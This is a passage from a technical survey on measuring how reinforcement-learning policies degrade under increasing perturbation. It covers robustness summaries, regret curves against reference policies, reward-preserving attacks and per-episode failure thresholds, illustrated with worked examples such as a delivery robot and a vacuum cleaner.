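| Share of return retained at 0.4 | 25% | 54% |
| Average loss per 0.1 of noise | 690 | 411 |
| Strength at which the return halves | 0.24 | above 0.4 |

The areas follow the formula of Zhao and colleagues, which adds up the returns and multiplies the sum by the step between levels:

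0.2 × (3,678.8 + 2,096.3 + 919.7) ≈ 1,339

The half-return strength comes from drawing a straight line between the returns at strengths 0.2 and 0.4. Half of the starting return of 3,678.8 is 1,839.4, and the line reaches that value at a strength of 0.24. The noise-trained version never falls to half of its starting return, so a tester can conclude only that its half-return strength is above 0.4.

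Training with noise does better on every summary, but the gap is much smaller when each version's loss is measured from the noise level at which it trained. The noise-trained policies, which trained at 0.2, lose 36% of their return between 0.2 and 0.4, while ordinary PPO, which trained at 0, loses 43% between 0 and 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues also correlated the area with training return across seven variants of PPO, once for each combination of task and type of change. Of the 20 correlations, which ranged from −0.946 to 0.324, 18 were negative. They concluded that choosing an algorithm by training return often means choosing the least robust one.

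The evidence for this is weaker than the count suggests. With only seven variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and three of the 20 are. The 20 correlations also aren't independent, because they all use the same variants. Another problem is that the training return of a policy trained with noise is measured with that noise present. On Walker2d, PPO trained with action noise had a training return 434 points lower than ordinary PPO, but the gap was only 82 when both ran without noise. Any variants among the seven that were trained with noise would have low training returns partly because their training environment was harder.

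The correlations are still a good reason to test under changed conditions instead of relying on training scores. Since 2019, tests have covered more conditions, but not always with more training runs or episodes per condition. *RobustRLlib* covers 273 perturbation settings but uses five training runs per algorithm, compared with 12 in Zhao and colleagues' study. Both use 20 episodes per condition.

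### Area under the curve

The area under the curve combines the results at all perturbation strengths into one number, which makes it a convenient main measure for comparing policies. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the policy's average return when every strength in the range is equally likely.

Testers calculate the area in different ways. The formula of Zhao and colleagues gives each of the three levels a width of 0.2, so it covers a total width of 0.6, although the levels span only 0.4. The trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines, gives 879 and 1,164 for the same two curves. For ordinary PPO under action noise on Walker2d, Zhao and colleagues published an area of 845.5, but their formula gives 1,339, so the published area can't come from these three returns and this formula alone. Areas are comparable only if they use the same levels and the same rule.

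When two curves cross, the choice of range can decide which policy wins. Rodić (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, a bachelor's thesis, compared ordinary PPO with a version that has memory on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. The table gives the return of the version with memory minus that of ordinary PPO:

| Observation noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
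|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −229 | −248 | −259 | −63 | +121 | +132 |

Over the whole range, the version with memory has the smaller area under the curve, and its return averages 99 points lower. Between noise levels of 0.3 and 0.5, its area is larger. If its lead of 132 points continued at higher noise, its area would also be larger overall in a test that went up to 0.9.

The area may also give most of its weight to conditions that rarely occur. On the vacuum cleaner's scale, three-quarters of the range lies above 6 centimetres, a noise level that only one home in twenty exceeds. A simple average over the eight levels would count the low strengths more heavily, but only because the tester placed more levels there. The manufacturer can weight each strength by how often it occurs if field data are available.

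### Share of return retained

The retained share is the return at a given perturbation strength divided by the return at zero perturbation. It allows comparisons between tasks with different reward scales, but it favours policies with a low return at zero. A policy that falls from 1,000 to 500 retains 50%, while one that falls from 400 to 300 retains 75% even though its return is lower at both strengths.

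Rodić used a related measure, the area divided by the width of the range and by the return at zero. The thesis's results section ranks the version with memory first on CartPole by this measure, although its area before division is smaller than that of ordinary PPO. Its low return at zero makes its later losses look small. The thesis's conclusion names a different version, trained with noise, as the best.

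The retained share also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the designer of Walker2d had added a constant that raised every episode's return by 2,000, ordinary PPO's return would fall from 5,678.8 to 2,919.7. It would retain 51% instead of 25% with the same behaviour, and its half-return strength would rise from 0.24 to above 0.4.

The retained share is meaningless when returns are negative. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) tested a controller that switches between a learned policy and a safe fallback. The noise was in the critic, which estimates how promising a situation is, rather than in the environment, but the arithmetic is the same. For an underwater vehicle, the average return fell from −559.8 to −658.3. Dividing the second by the first gives a retained share of 118%, even though the policy got worse. For a wheeled robot, the return fell from 23.4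 to −22.3, a share of −95%. Both robots reached their goal in every episode at every noise level.

A fixed scale avoids these problems. *RobustRLlib* converts each average return R into

100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the same for every policy and every strength. For LunarLander, R_min is the return of a random policy, −213.9, and R_max is that of a trained reference policy, 136.9. A policy whose return falls from 100 to −50 goes from 89 to 47 on this scale. Adding a constant to all the returns, including the references, would not change either figure. The scale doesn't allow for a fall in the best achievable return as the environment gets harder, which requires a reference curve.

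### Slope and threshold strength

A slope is the return lost per unit of strength. Adding a constant to the returns doesn't change it, but doubling all rewards doubles it. A policy that always fails has a slope of zero, so a tester should always report the return at zero strength along with the slope.

A single slope also doesn't show where the losses occur. On Walker2d, ordinary PPO lost 1,582 points as noise rose from 0 to 0.2 and another 1,177 from 0.2 to 0.4. The noise-trained version lost only 553 in the first interval but 1,093 in the second, almost as much as ordinary PPO. Its advantage comes mostly at noise levels up to the one it trained with.

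The threshold strength is easier to use in decisions because it has the units of the perturbation, but it depends on the mark the tester chooses. If the mark is half of each policy's starting return, a policy that starts badly has a lower standard to meet, so a fixed mark, such as a 50% success rate, is usually better for comparing policies.

A policy that never falls below the mark has no measured threshold. Leaving such policies out of an average would exclude the most robust ones, and using the highest tested strength as their threshold would underestimate their robustness. The median avoids both problems as long as more than half of the policies have a threshold within the tested range. If seven of 12 policies fall below the mark at 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.36, and five never do, the median is halfway between the sixth and seventh values, at 0.33.

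### Fitted sigmoids

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, and fitting one to the results smooths out some of the random variation between levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, needed such a fit to learn a reward function from poor demonstrations. They trained policies for five Atari games and five simulated robots and replaced an increasing share η of their actions with random ones, from none to all. To the returns they fitted

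R(η) = y₀ + c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀)))

For a falling curve with positive c, k is negative, y₀ is the lower limit and y₀ + c is the upper limit. The curve is steepest at η = x₀, where the return is halfway between the limits and the slope is ck/4.

The midpoint x₀ is the perturbation strength at which the return is halfway between its starting value and its lower limit, not the strength at which it is half its starting value. If the return falls from 1,000 to a lower limit of 600, x₀ is the strength at which the return passes 800, and the return never falls to 500.

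Chen and colleagues report an average R² of 0.996, where 1 means the fitted curve passes through every point. The robots were tested at 20 noise levels, so a close fit is good evidence that their curves are S-shaped. The Atari games were tested at only five levels, and a curve with four adjustable parameters can pass close to five points even if the true shape is different. Many different sigmoids would perfectly fit the three levels in the Walker2d example.

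The highest level also matters because if a test stops while the return is still falling, the program has to estimate the lower limit by extrapolation, and a small error at the last level can move the midpoint a long way. Chen and colleagues measured this limit directly by going all the way to random actions. A sigmoid is also the wrong shape for a policy that fails at two pushes per second and recovers at four, because the curve can only go in one direction. Plotting the measured points with the fit makes such errors visible.

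### Survival bonuses and early termination

In many walking tasks, the robot receives a fixed bonus for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. Chen and colleagues switched off this early termination for two of their robots, Hopper and Ant, in both training and testing. They explain that with early termination, the return increases almost linearly with the episode's length, so a learned reward function that just gives +1 per step would look nearly perfect.

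Their concern was reward learning, but the same feature can shape a degradation curve. Suppose a robot earns 3 points per step, 1 for staying upright and 2 for moving forward, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. If it falls with probability h at each step, its expected return is

3 × (1 − (1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰) / h

| Chance of falling per step | Average return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,897 |
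| 0.003 | 950 |
| 0.01 | 300 |

The robot walks equally well in every row, earning 3 points per step until it falls, so the curve shows how long it stays up. A robot that responds to noise by standing still would get 1,000 points, more than one that walks properly but has a 0.3% chance of falling at each step.

If the episode continues after a fall and the robot keeps collecting the bonus, even a robot that falls immediately gets close to 1,000 points, which raises the lower end of the curve. In tasks where a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its target, crashing early can improve the return if a crash ends the episode, so the curve may rise as the policy gets worse.

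If a policy trained with a termination rule, it is better to keep that rule in the test and report the episode length, the distance covered and the share of episodes without a fall alongside the return. Without the rule, the robot would spend part of the test lying on the ground, a situation it never faced in training. For a walking humanoid robot, *RobustRLlib* reports the share of 20-second episodes that the robot survives as a separate score.

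### Reporting the spread of returns

Two policies with the same average return can differ greatly in how consistent they are from one episode to the next. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, and another that makes a decent breakfast every day. They recommend measuring the spread of a policy's returns with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To calculate it, the tester finds the median return, measures how far each episode's return is from it, and takes the median of those distances. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the returns, is an alternative.

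Both measures are insensitive to unusual episodes, which can be a disadvantage in a robustness test. Suppose an excellent breakfast scores 100, burnt eggs score 0 and the steady robot always scores 85:

| | Unreliable robot | Steady robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 36 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 20% of episodes | 25 | 85 |

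Neither the MAD nor the interquartile range reflects the burnt eggs, because burning happens in fewer than a quarter of the episodes. The mean of the worst episodes is more useful if the tester is worried about occasional failures. It needs a fairly large sample, because the worst 20% of 20 episodes is only four episodes.

Flageat and colleagues combine the average and the spread in a lower confidence bound,

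mean return − α × MAD

where the user chooses α according to how much unreliability matters. Despite its name, it is a penalised score and not a confidence interval. They tested four algorithms with 256 episodes per policy and ten training runs each. With action noise on Ant, a four-legged robot, SAC had an average return of 6,752 and a MAD of 119. An evolution strategy, which improves a policy by trying random changes to its weights, had a lower return of 4,349 but a MAD of only 0.9. At the α of 2,000 in their results, the evolution strategy is far ahead. From these averages, the order changes at an α of about 20, so a user who counts one point of spread as equal to ten points of return would still choose SAC.

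Those experiments used the same noise in training and testing, so they contain no degradation curves. But the same measures can be calculated at every level of a graded test, and they may change how the curve is read. In *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025), the average return of TD3, a standard algorithm, fell slightly more slowly under increasing action noise than that of the paper's own method. However, TD3's results varied much more, and the paper calls its apparent robustness "misleading". Whether that is fair depends on how the policy will be used. Someone who runs it thousands of times and cares only about the total return would still prefer the higher average, while someone with a single expensive robot may not.

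## Separating a harder environment from a failing policy

A degradation curve can fall because the policy is making mistakes or because the perturbation has made the task harder for every possible policy, in which case even a perfect one would lose some return. To separate the two causes, the tester has to find out what return a good policy could get at the same perturbation strength.

### A choice between two routes

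Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by two routes. The short route crosses three patches of ice. On each patch the robot falls with probability p, which ends the episode without a reward. If it crosses all three, it earns 10. The safe route has no ice but takes longer, and it always pays 6. The robot trained at p = 0, so its policy always takes the short route, and its expected return is

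J(π, p) = 10 (1 − p)³

| p | Policy (short route) | Better of the two routes | Policy's shortfall | Route chosen by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 0 | 6.65 |
| 0.2 | 5.12 | 6 | 0.88 | 5.56 |
| 0.3 | 3.43 | 6 | 2.57 | 4.72 |

At p = 0.1 the policy has lost 2.71 points, all because of the ice, since the safe route would have returned less. At p = 0.2 it has lost 4.88 points. The best possible return has fallen by 4 points, from 10 to 6, and the policy could have avoided losing the other 0.88 by taking the safe route. The policy's route becomes worse than the safe one above p ≈ 0.157, where 10(1 − p)³ = 6.

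Nothing in the degradation curve marks this point. The curve is steepest at p = 0, where the policy's choice is right, and then gradually flattens. The return falls to half its starting value at p ≈ 0.206, but even there the safe route would have earned only 1 point more.

### Reference curves

A reference curve shows how a comparison policy performs at the same strengths. Testers can choose from several:

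- A random policy picks every action with equal probability, so its curve shows what a robot earns without any skill.
- A retrained policy comes from the same training algorithm, run again at each strength. Its curve is J(π_σ, σ).
- The best known controller is whatever scores highest at that strength, such as a hand-written program, a planner with access to the simulator's full state, or a person with a joystick.

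The random policy's score can also change with perturbation strength, so the tester should run it at every strength. In the example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose its route earns 8 without ice and 4.72 at p = 0.3. Because it takes the safe route half the time, it earns more than the trained policy once p exceeds 0.157.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) halved and doubled gravity, cart mass and pole mass in two balancing tasks and trained each algorithm ten times per change, which makes 60 training runs per algorithm and task for only two strengths on each axis. The paper kept the hyperparameters tuned for the normal environment to test how well the algorithms carry over. This would weaken a reference curve, because hyperparameters that suit normal gravity may train a poor policy at double gravity.

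The tester also should not use the returns that a retrained policy earned while it was learning. When Rajan and colleagues trained agents in environments with random jumps between states, returns during training fell gradually as the noise rose, and were already clearly lower at a noise level of 0.02. Yet separate evaluation runs at the end of training showed that the agents had still learned well. The tester therefore needs to run the reference policy and the tested policy under the same test conditions.

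For small games, a tester can compute the highest achievable return without any training. Given a full table of transitions, dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the game to find the best action in every state and the return that follows from it.

A weak controller's results are a poor guide to what is achievable. In *APEX* (2026), a simulated robot arm inserts a peg into a hole at increasing levels of joint friction. Direct replay, the comparison method, succeeded in 20% of attempts at the lowest friction and 7% at the highest. The paper's own method led by 60 percentage points at the lowest friction and 80 at the highest, so its success rate must have risen from about 80% to 87%. A tester who saw only the replay results might have concluded that friction made the task harder for every controller.

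### The regret curve

The regret of a policy at strength σ is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

regret(π, σ) = J*(σ) − J(π, σ)

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines regret the same way for a single environment, where the best policy is chosen from a stated class with access to the true environment. Plotting regret against perturbation strength gives the regret curve. For the delivery robot, the curve passes through 0, 0, 0.88 and 2.57.

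Outside small examples, nobody knows J*(σ), so the tester replaces it with the highest return of any policy tested at that strength, including the policy under test. The true optimum may be higher, so a regret of zero may only mean that nobody has found a better policy. A clearly positive regret is still good evidence that the policy could do better.

Taking the highest of several measured returns also favours lucky results. Suppose five policies all succeed 80% of the time and each runs for 100 episodes. The highest measured rate will average about 85%, which suggests a regret of about 5 points when the true regret is zero. The tester can avoid this by choosing the best reference with one set of episodes and measuring its return with another.

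A regret curve can also have a threshold strength, the point where regret first exceeds a stated amount. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies a similar idea to changes in where episodes start. It samples 100 random distributions of starting states and counts how many keep a policy's regret within a small limit. Computing exact regrets requires solving the control problem again for every sample. According to the paper, this can take a prohibitive amount of computation, so it also derives an approximation that takes less. A graded test with eight levels needs only eight new solutions per axis, but each may take several training runs.

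Regret returns to zero when a task becomes impossible. In the grid worlds of Baur and colleagues, for example, good and bad policies earn the same at a replacement probability of 0.8. The tester should therefore plot the best reference curve next to the regret curve to show whether low regret comes from a good policy or an impossible task.

### What the policy could have known

The best achievable return is usually that of a controller that knows the strength of the perturbation, but the tested policy may be unable to detect it. Suppose the delivery robot cannot tell how slippery the ice is, and p is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The short route earns 6.46 on average and the safe route earns 6, so the robot does best by always taking the short route. It still has an average regret of 0.86 compared with a controller that knows p. Only better information, such as a thermometer reading,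 could remove that regret.

Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, compared two investment policies with such an all-knowing controller, or oracle. In their simulation, an asset's expected return switches from positive to negative partway through the episode. The oracle changes its investment at once, while the policies have to infer the switch from noisy returns. A policy trained on assets with a constant expected return adjusted slowly. One trained on assets with a changing expected return adjusted much faster and did substantially better over the whole episode. No policy that sees only past returns can react as fast as the oracle, so the difference between the two policies is better evidence of avoidable loss than the difference between either policy and the oracle.

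A designer who must choose one route without knowing p could pick the one with the smaller maximum regret. Between p = 0 and p = 0.3, that maximum is 2.57 for the short route and 4 for the safe one. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) shows why this rule works well when successes earn much more than failures. In one example, successes earn between 75 and 100 and failures between −1 and 0. A success therefore has a regret of at most 25, while a failure where success was possible has a regret of at least 75. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the rule chooses such a policy. A failure in an impossible environment has a regret of at most 1, so it hardly affects the choice.

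### When the original policy beats the retrained one

A policy retrained at the test strength can earn less than a policy trained without any noise, so it is not a reliable upper bound. Bono and colleagues found this repeatedly in experiments with 60 game variants (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout). In each comparison, one group of agents trained in the test environment and another trained in a different one, usually the game without injected noise. Both groups then played in the test environment, so the comparison was between J(π_σ, σ) and J(π₀, σ).

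The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two algorithms that here kept a table of estimated values for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and played 10 test episodes after every 10 training episodes. Every result is an average over 500 agents. On the hardest Pac-Man grid, agents trained without noise earned more in the noisy games than agents trained with it, under both algorithms, both exploration methods and both noise levels. Bono and colleagues also found cases of this in Pong and Breakout, though agents trained with noise did better in some games.

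The effect did not depend on the artificial noise. In one Pac-Man variant, a ghost that tries to walk into a wall jumps to a random square. Agents trained against ordinary random ghosts did better in this variant than agents trained in it. Changing the computer's paddle in Pong gave a similar result with a smaller margin, although the text and a figure caption in the 2024 version are inconsistent about which paddle the agents trained against.

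With 500 agents in each group, even small differences in average score are reliable. A difference of a fifth of the standard deviation between agents is more than three standard errors. But if scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen agent trained without noise would, with that difference, beat a randomly chosen agent trained with noise only 56% of the time. A training method's average advantage across 500 runs may therefore matter little to someone who trains a single policy.

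An agent trained in the noisy game could in principle have learned the same behaviour as the agent trained in the quiet game, so the best policy for the noisy game earns at least as much there as either agent. The first agent's lower score therefore shows that its training did not produce the best policy, not that a policy for the quiet game is the best one for the noisy game. The noise differs from game to game, so this agent has to learn from rules that keep changing slightly. MIT's article suggests that the game may be easier to learn without this interference.

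To look for an explanation, Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action the agents had tried during training. They measured the difference in exploration as

D = P_L + P_G

where P_L is the share of combinations that only the agents trained in the test environment tried, and P_G is the share that only the other agents tried. On average, D was significantly higher in games where the agents trained in the test environment won. In one Pac-Man game that they won, they had tried a large share of combinations that the other agents never tried. Where the other agents won, both groups had often explored nearly the same combinations.

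Bono and colleagues also correlated D with the difference in return, and found coefficients of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. The 2024 version defines this difference as R_L − R_G, the return of agents trained in the test environment minus that of the others. The positive correlations therefore mean that training in the test environment helped more where exploration differed more, which agrees with the group comparison. If the subtraction were reversed, the same coefficients would contradict that comparison, so anyone quoting them should state the definition.

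The correlations do not establish a cause, even with consistent signs. They are moderate at best, and exploration may partly result from good play, because an agent that survives longer sees more of the board.

The experiments also have a narrow scope. Most of them used tables instead of neural networks, and 1,000 episodes is a short training run. A supplementary test with DQN, which uses a neural network, gave consistent results in Pac-Man after 10,000 episodes, with 50 agents per result. The games were still small, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs in robot simulators or in longer training.

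Other studies found that training with noise helped. Zhao and colleagues (2019) found that it improved results under noisy observations and noisy actions, but had no clear benefit when the noise was in the environment itself. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trained language-model agents with ambiguous instructions and imperfect tool feedback, and these agents beat the other methods in tests with and without noise. The benefit depended on how the noise was added during training. Agents trained with noise but without the paper's controlled injection did worse than agents trained without noise on all four scores reported for this comparison, for example 13.25 against 16.00.

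In practice, a graded test works better with more than one reference policy at each perturbation strength. If the tester has trained a policy at each of eight strengths, running every policy at every strength means testing 64 combinations instead of 8, but requires no further training. The highest return at each strength is a better estimate of what is achievable there than the return of the policy trained at that strength.

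### Curves that rise

A policy whose score rises because the task has become easier may still score lower than it could. Suppose a vacuum cleaner trained on thick carpet cleans 100 squares per episode there and 110 on thin carpet, where its wheels slip less. If a policy retrained on thin carpet cleans 140, the original policy has a regret of 30 squares there. The original policy may be driving too cautiously for a floor with better grip.

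A perturbation can also help a policy recover from its own mistakes. Suppose the vacuum cleaner sometimes gets stuck between two chair legs and repeats the same two movements until its battery is empty. If the tester replaces 1% of its actions with random ones, it gets a chance to break the pattern about once every 100 steps. As the share of random actions grows, its score may rise at first, then fall as they cause more collisions. The best reference curve would not show the early rise, because a good controller never gets stuck. Regret therefore falls while the policy's score is rising.

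Small rises may be due to chance. The increase from about 80% to 87% in *APEX* would be only 1.3 standard errors if each figure came from 100 independent attempts.

Changing a parameter such as mass or friction may make the task easier in one direction and harder in the other. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trained policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the mass and friction coefficients at 1.0, and tested them above and below those values. Unlike the rival methods, its own method had returns that were symmetrical around the training values, which the paper presents as a sign of stability and predictability. But if a lighter robot is easier to control, a policy that loses the same amount in both directions has a larger regret on the light side. Whether symmetry is desirable therefore depends on the best reference curve.

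The usual summaries are harder to interpret when a curve rises. A curve that dips below a mark and recovers crosses it more than once, but the threshold strength gives only the first crossing. In the area under the curve, a gain at one strength can cancel a loss at another.

### Attacks that leave part of the reward achievable

Instead of measuring afterwards how much harder the environment became, Schott and colleagues limit the difficulty in advance. Their reward-preserving attacks disturb a policy only as much as a good policy could withstand. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return still achievable after action a in state s. An attack is α-reward-preserving if

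Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

where Q_normal is the value without an attack and Q_worst the value under the most harmful attack allowed. At α = 1 the attack may not reduce the achievable return at all, and at α = 0 it may do its worst.

The setting α is a fraction of the gap between the normal and worst-case values. Suppose an attacker can raise p, the delivery robot's chance of falling, to at most 0.3. For the short route, the normal value is 10 and the worst is 3.43. With α = 0.6, the robot must still be able to earn 3.43 + 0.6 × 6.57 = 7.37, which limits p to just under 0.1. If α were a fraction of the normal value instead, the robot would need to earn only 6, and p could reach 0.157.

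The permitted strength also varies from place to place. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge, where an attack that removes nearly all the information from the agent's observations would make crossing practically impossible. On open ground, the agent can recover from the same attack. An attack of fixed strength will therefore often be too weak in the open or too strong on the bridge.

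With neural networks, nobody knows the best achievable return under an attack. Schott and colleagues approximate it using a reference policy, which is a copy that lags slightly behind the policy in training. A network predicts this copy's return for each attack strength η. At each step, the program checks 40 candidate strengths and finds the largest one that satisfies the condition. It then draws the actual strength at random, with 99% of draws staying within that limit.

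The first test ran the attacks against a fixed HalfCheetah policy. Lower values of α led to stronger attacks and lower returns, as intended. The reference in this test was the policy itself, so α controlled how much of its own return the policy could keep. The result confirms that α sets the attack strength, but it cannot show whether returns fell because the task became harder or because the policy failed.

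Next, Schott and colleagues trained the policy for another 30 million steps against these attacks and tested the resulting policies over a range of fixed strengths. Among the intermediate settings, policies trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 coped with a wide range of strengths, and α = 0.6 did best. Policies trained against a single strength did well near that strength but poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Policies trained against randomly drawn strengths did well over a wider range, but not as well as those trained with α = 0.6.

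These profiles are another case in which a retrained policy does not give an upper bound. In the main comparison, the policy trained at α = 0.6 earned more at every positive strength than the policies trained at fixed strengths. With the other attack types in the appendix, some specialised policies earned slightly more in the conditions they had trained for. The comparison is not quite like for like. Two of the three attack types use the policy's own network to find a harmful direction, so two policies may face different disturbances at the same η.

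The evidence comes from one simulated robot, with attacks only on its observations and three training runs per setting. Schott and colleagues also chose the best settings by comparing results on the same task, which tends to overstate how well those settings perform.

It is better to keep p on the strength axis of a graded test and plot the best achievable return as a second curve. Using the achievable return as the strength axis would make each level equally hard on every axis. But the delivery robot's best achievable return is 6 for every p above 0.157, so all those strengths would share one position, although the policy's own return keeps falling.

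## Finding where and why the policy fails along the curve

A reference curve can show that a policy loses more return than necessary at some perturbation strength, but not what goes wrong there. Suppose the vacuum cleaner succeeds in 75 of 100 episodes when its distance sensor has 8.5 centimetres of noise, and in 55 of 100 at 12 centimetres. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But these success rates don't show whether the loss happens at one strength or across the whole interval, which episodes it affects, or what the robot does differently in them.

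### What an average curve can hide

Let an episode's score be the share of the floor that the robot cleans, and compare two policies. With the first, each episode has its own breaking point. The robot cleans the whole floor at any strength below it and nothing above it, and the breaking points lie evenly between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. With the second policy, every episode gets a little worse as the noise rises. Both can have the same average:

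J(σ) = 1 − (σ − 0.1) / 0.4, for σ between 0.1 and 0.5

| σ | Average score | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 75% of episodes score 100%, the rest 0% | every episode scores 75% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% of episodes score 100%, the rest 0% | every episode scores 50% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 25% of episodes score 100%, the rest 0% | every episode scores 25% |

The individual scores at any of these levels tell the policies apart, but a tester who kept only the averages can't recover the difference.

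Psychologists have the same problem with averaged learning curves. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy at a different moment. Their average accuracy rose gradually, although no individual learner's did.

If episodes can only succeed or fail, even the individual results at one level are ambiguous. Half the episodes may fail at 0.3 because half the rooms are too difficult at that strength, or because the robot has a 50% chance of failing in every room. Toxicologists call the corresponding explanations of animal deaths "individual tolerance" and "stochastic death". *Modelling survival* (Ashauer, Albert and colleagues, 2016) reports that the two models often fit survival data about equally well. For small crustaceans exposed to four pesticides, stochastic death fitted the original four-day tests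 better, but individual tolerance better predicted most of the later tests with pulsed exposure. A tester with a simulator can tell the two explanations apart by rerunning each room many times from the same starting condition, which a toxicologist can't do with a dead animal.

### Thresholds of individual episodes

With shared seeds and scaled noise, only the size of the sensor errors changes between levels, so the tester can follow one episode along the axis. Its threshold is the strength at which its score first falls below a fixed mark, here 90% of the floor:

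| Share of floor cleaned at | 6 cm | 8.5 cm | 12 cm | 17 cm | 24 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode A | 96% | 95% | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| Episode B | 95% | 93% | 94% | 22% | 17% |
| Episode C | 94% | 30% | 92% | 25% | 16% |

Episodes A and B each fail abruptly, but at different perturbation strengths. If most episodes do the same, the average curve slopes because their failure points vary. If most episodes instead decline a little at each level, the policy degrades gradually.

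Episode C has no single threshold, because it fails at 8.5 centimetres, succeeds at 12 and fails again at 17. For such episodes, the tester should report every switch between success and failure. Performance in an episode may also decline in stages. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found that several connected pieces fit the learning curves of 25,280 people better than one smooth law, even after allowing for the extra parameters.

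The tester can show the typical shape of a failure by lining up the episodes at their own thresholds before averaging them. Smith and Ell did this with real learners and found that accuracy jumped by about 40 percentage points between two blocks of six trials. They also warn that the alignment can exaggerate a jump. For example, a robot might succeed half the time at every strength, purely by chance. If its episodes are lined up at the first failure, they show 100% success just before that point and 0% at it, even though the robot's chance of success never changed. Success returns to 50% further along the axis, which shows that the drop is an artefact. Smith and Ell used simulations to check that their own jump was almost entirely real.

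Each threshold is measured in one room with one set of sensor errors. To find out which matters more, the tester can run each of 20 rooms with ten different sets of errors. If the ten thresholds for each room are close together but differ between rooms, some rooms are harder than others, as under individual tolerance. If the thresholds vary as much within a room as between rooms, the failures depend mainly on chance.

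These comparisons require each random event to get the same random number at every strength. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why reusing a seed doesn't guarantee this. A generator produces numbers in a fixed order. If the program draws one each time the robot hits something, to decide how it bounces, one extra collision changes every later bounce. Using a separate generator for the sensor noise stops the extra collision from changing the noise, but the later bounces still change.

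Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "sensor error, step 340", so earlier events can't affect it. They also suggest a placebo check, which adds random draws that should have no effect. If the outcome changes, the numbers are misaligned, though an unchanged outcome doesn't prove they are aligned.

### Steep slopes and real jumps

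Sometimes average performance seems to drop abruptly between two perturbation levels. Whether it can actually be discontinuous there depends on how the tester constructed the perturbation axis.

Take a mixture of two transition functions, in which the simulator follows P₁ with probability λ at each step and P₀ otherwise. If the number of states is finite and the policy is fixed, P₀ and P₁ become tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Let R list the expected reward in each state. The discounted values of the states then satisfy

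V = R + γ P_λ V, so V = (I − γ P_λ)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. Every entry of P_λ is a straight-line function of λ, so solving these equations gives each value as one polynomial in λ divided by another. The denominator is never zero when γ is below 1. The policy's value therefore changes smoothly with λ and cannot jump. The same is true of an undiscounted return over a fixed number of steps, which is simply a polynomial in λ.

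A smooth curve can still be very steep. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and P₁ always sends the robot down the stairs. The robot finishes the episode with probability (1 − λ)¹⁰⁰⁰:

| λ | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 61% | 37% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.004% |

A tester who tried only 0 and 0.01 would see a cliff where there is a smooth slope.

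Without discounting or a time limit, the curve can jump even in a finite problem. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves that the probability of eventually reaching a goal is continuous as long as the same transitions remain possible, but may drop abruptly where one of them reaches probability zero. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is stuck between two chair legs and escapes with probability p at each step. With unlimited time, it is certain to escape if p is above zero and never escapes if p = 0. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the probability of escape is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which rises steeply from zero but has no jump.

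Changing a physical parameter can also cause a jump. Suppose half the dirt lies beyond a door sill, and the robot's wheels can climb at most 15 millimetres. Raising the sill from 15 to 15.1 millimetres then halves the robot's return. But if the robot hits the sill at a different speed in each episode, the highest sill it can climb also varies, and the average return falls gradually as the sill gets higher.

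Engineers call a bifurcation "hard" when a system abruptly leaves its steady state as a parameter passes a critical value. *Adaptive Detection of Instabilities* describes a procedure that uses measurements to estimate the critical value and then moves the parameter towards it. The procedure found the critical value in every experiment.

### How much loss a small change allows

The simulation lemma puts a limit on how steep the curve can be. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 for the study of exploration, and it compares the values of one policy in two environments. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and don't change, and the next-state probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation in every state. Then

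| V(s) − V̂(s) | ≤ γ δ / (1 − γ)²

where V and V̂ are the policy's discounted values in the two environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it with a distance twice as large and an extra term for changed rewards.

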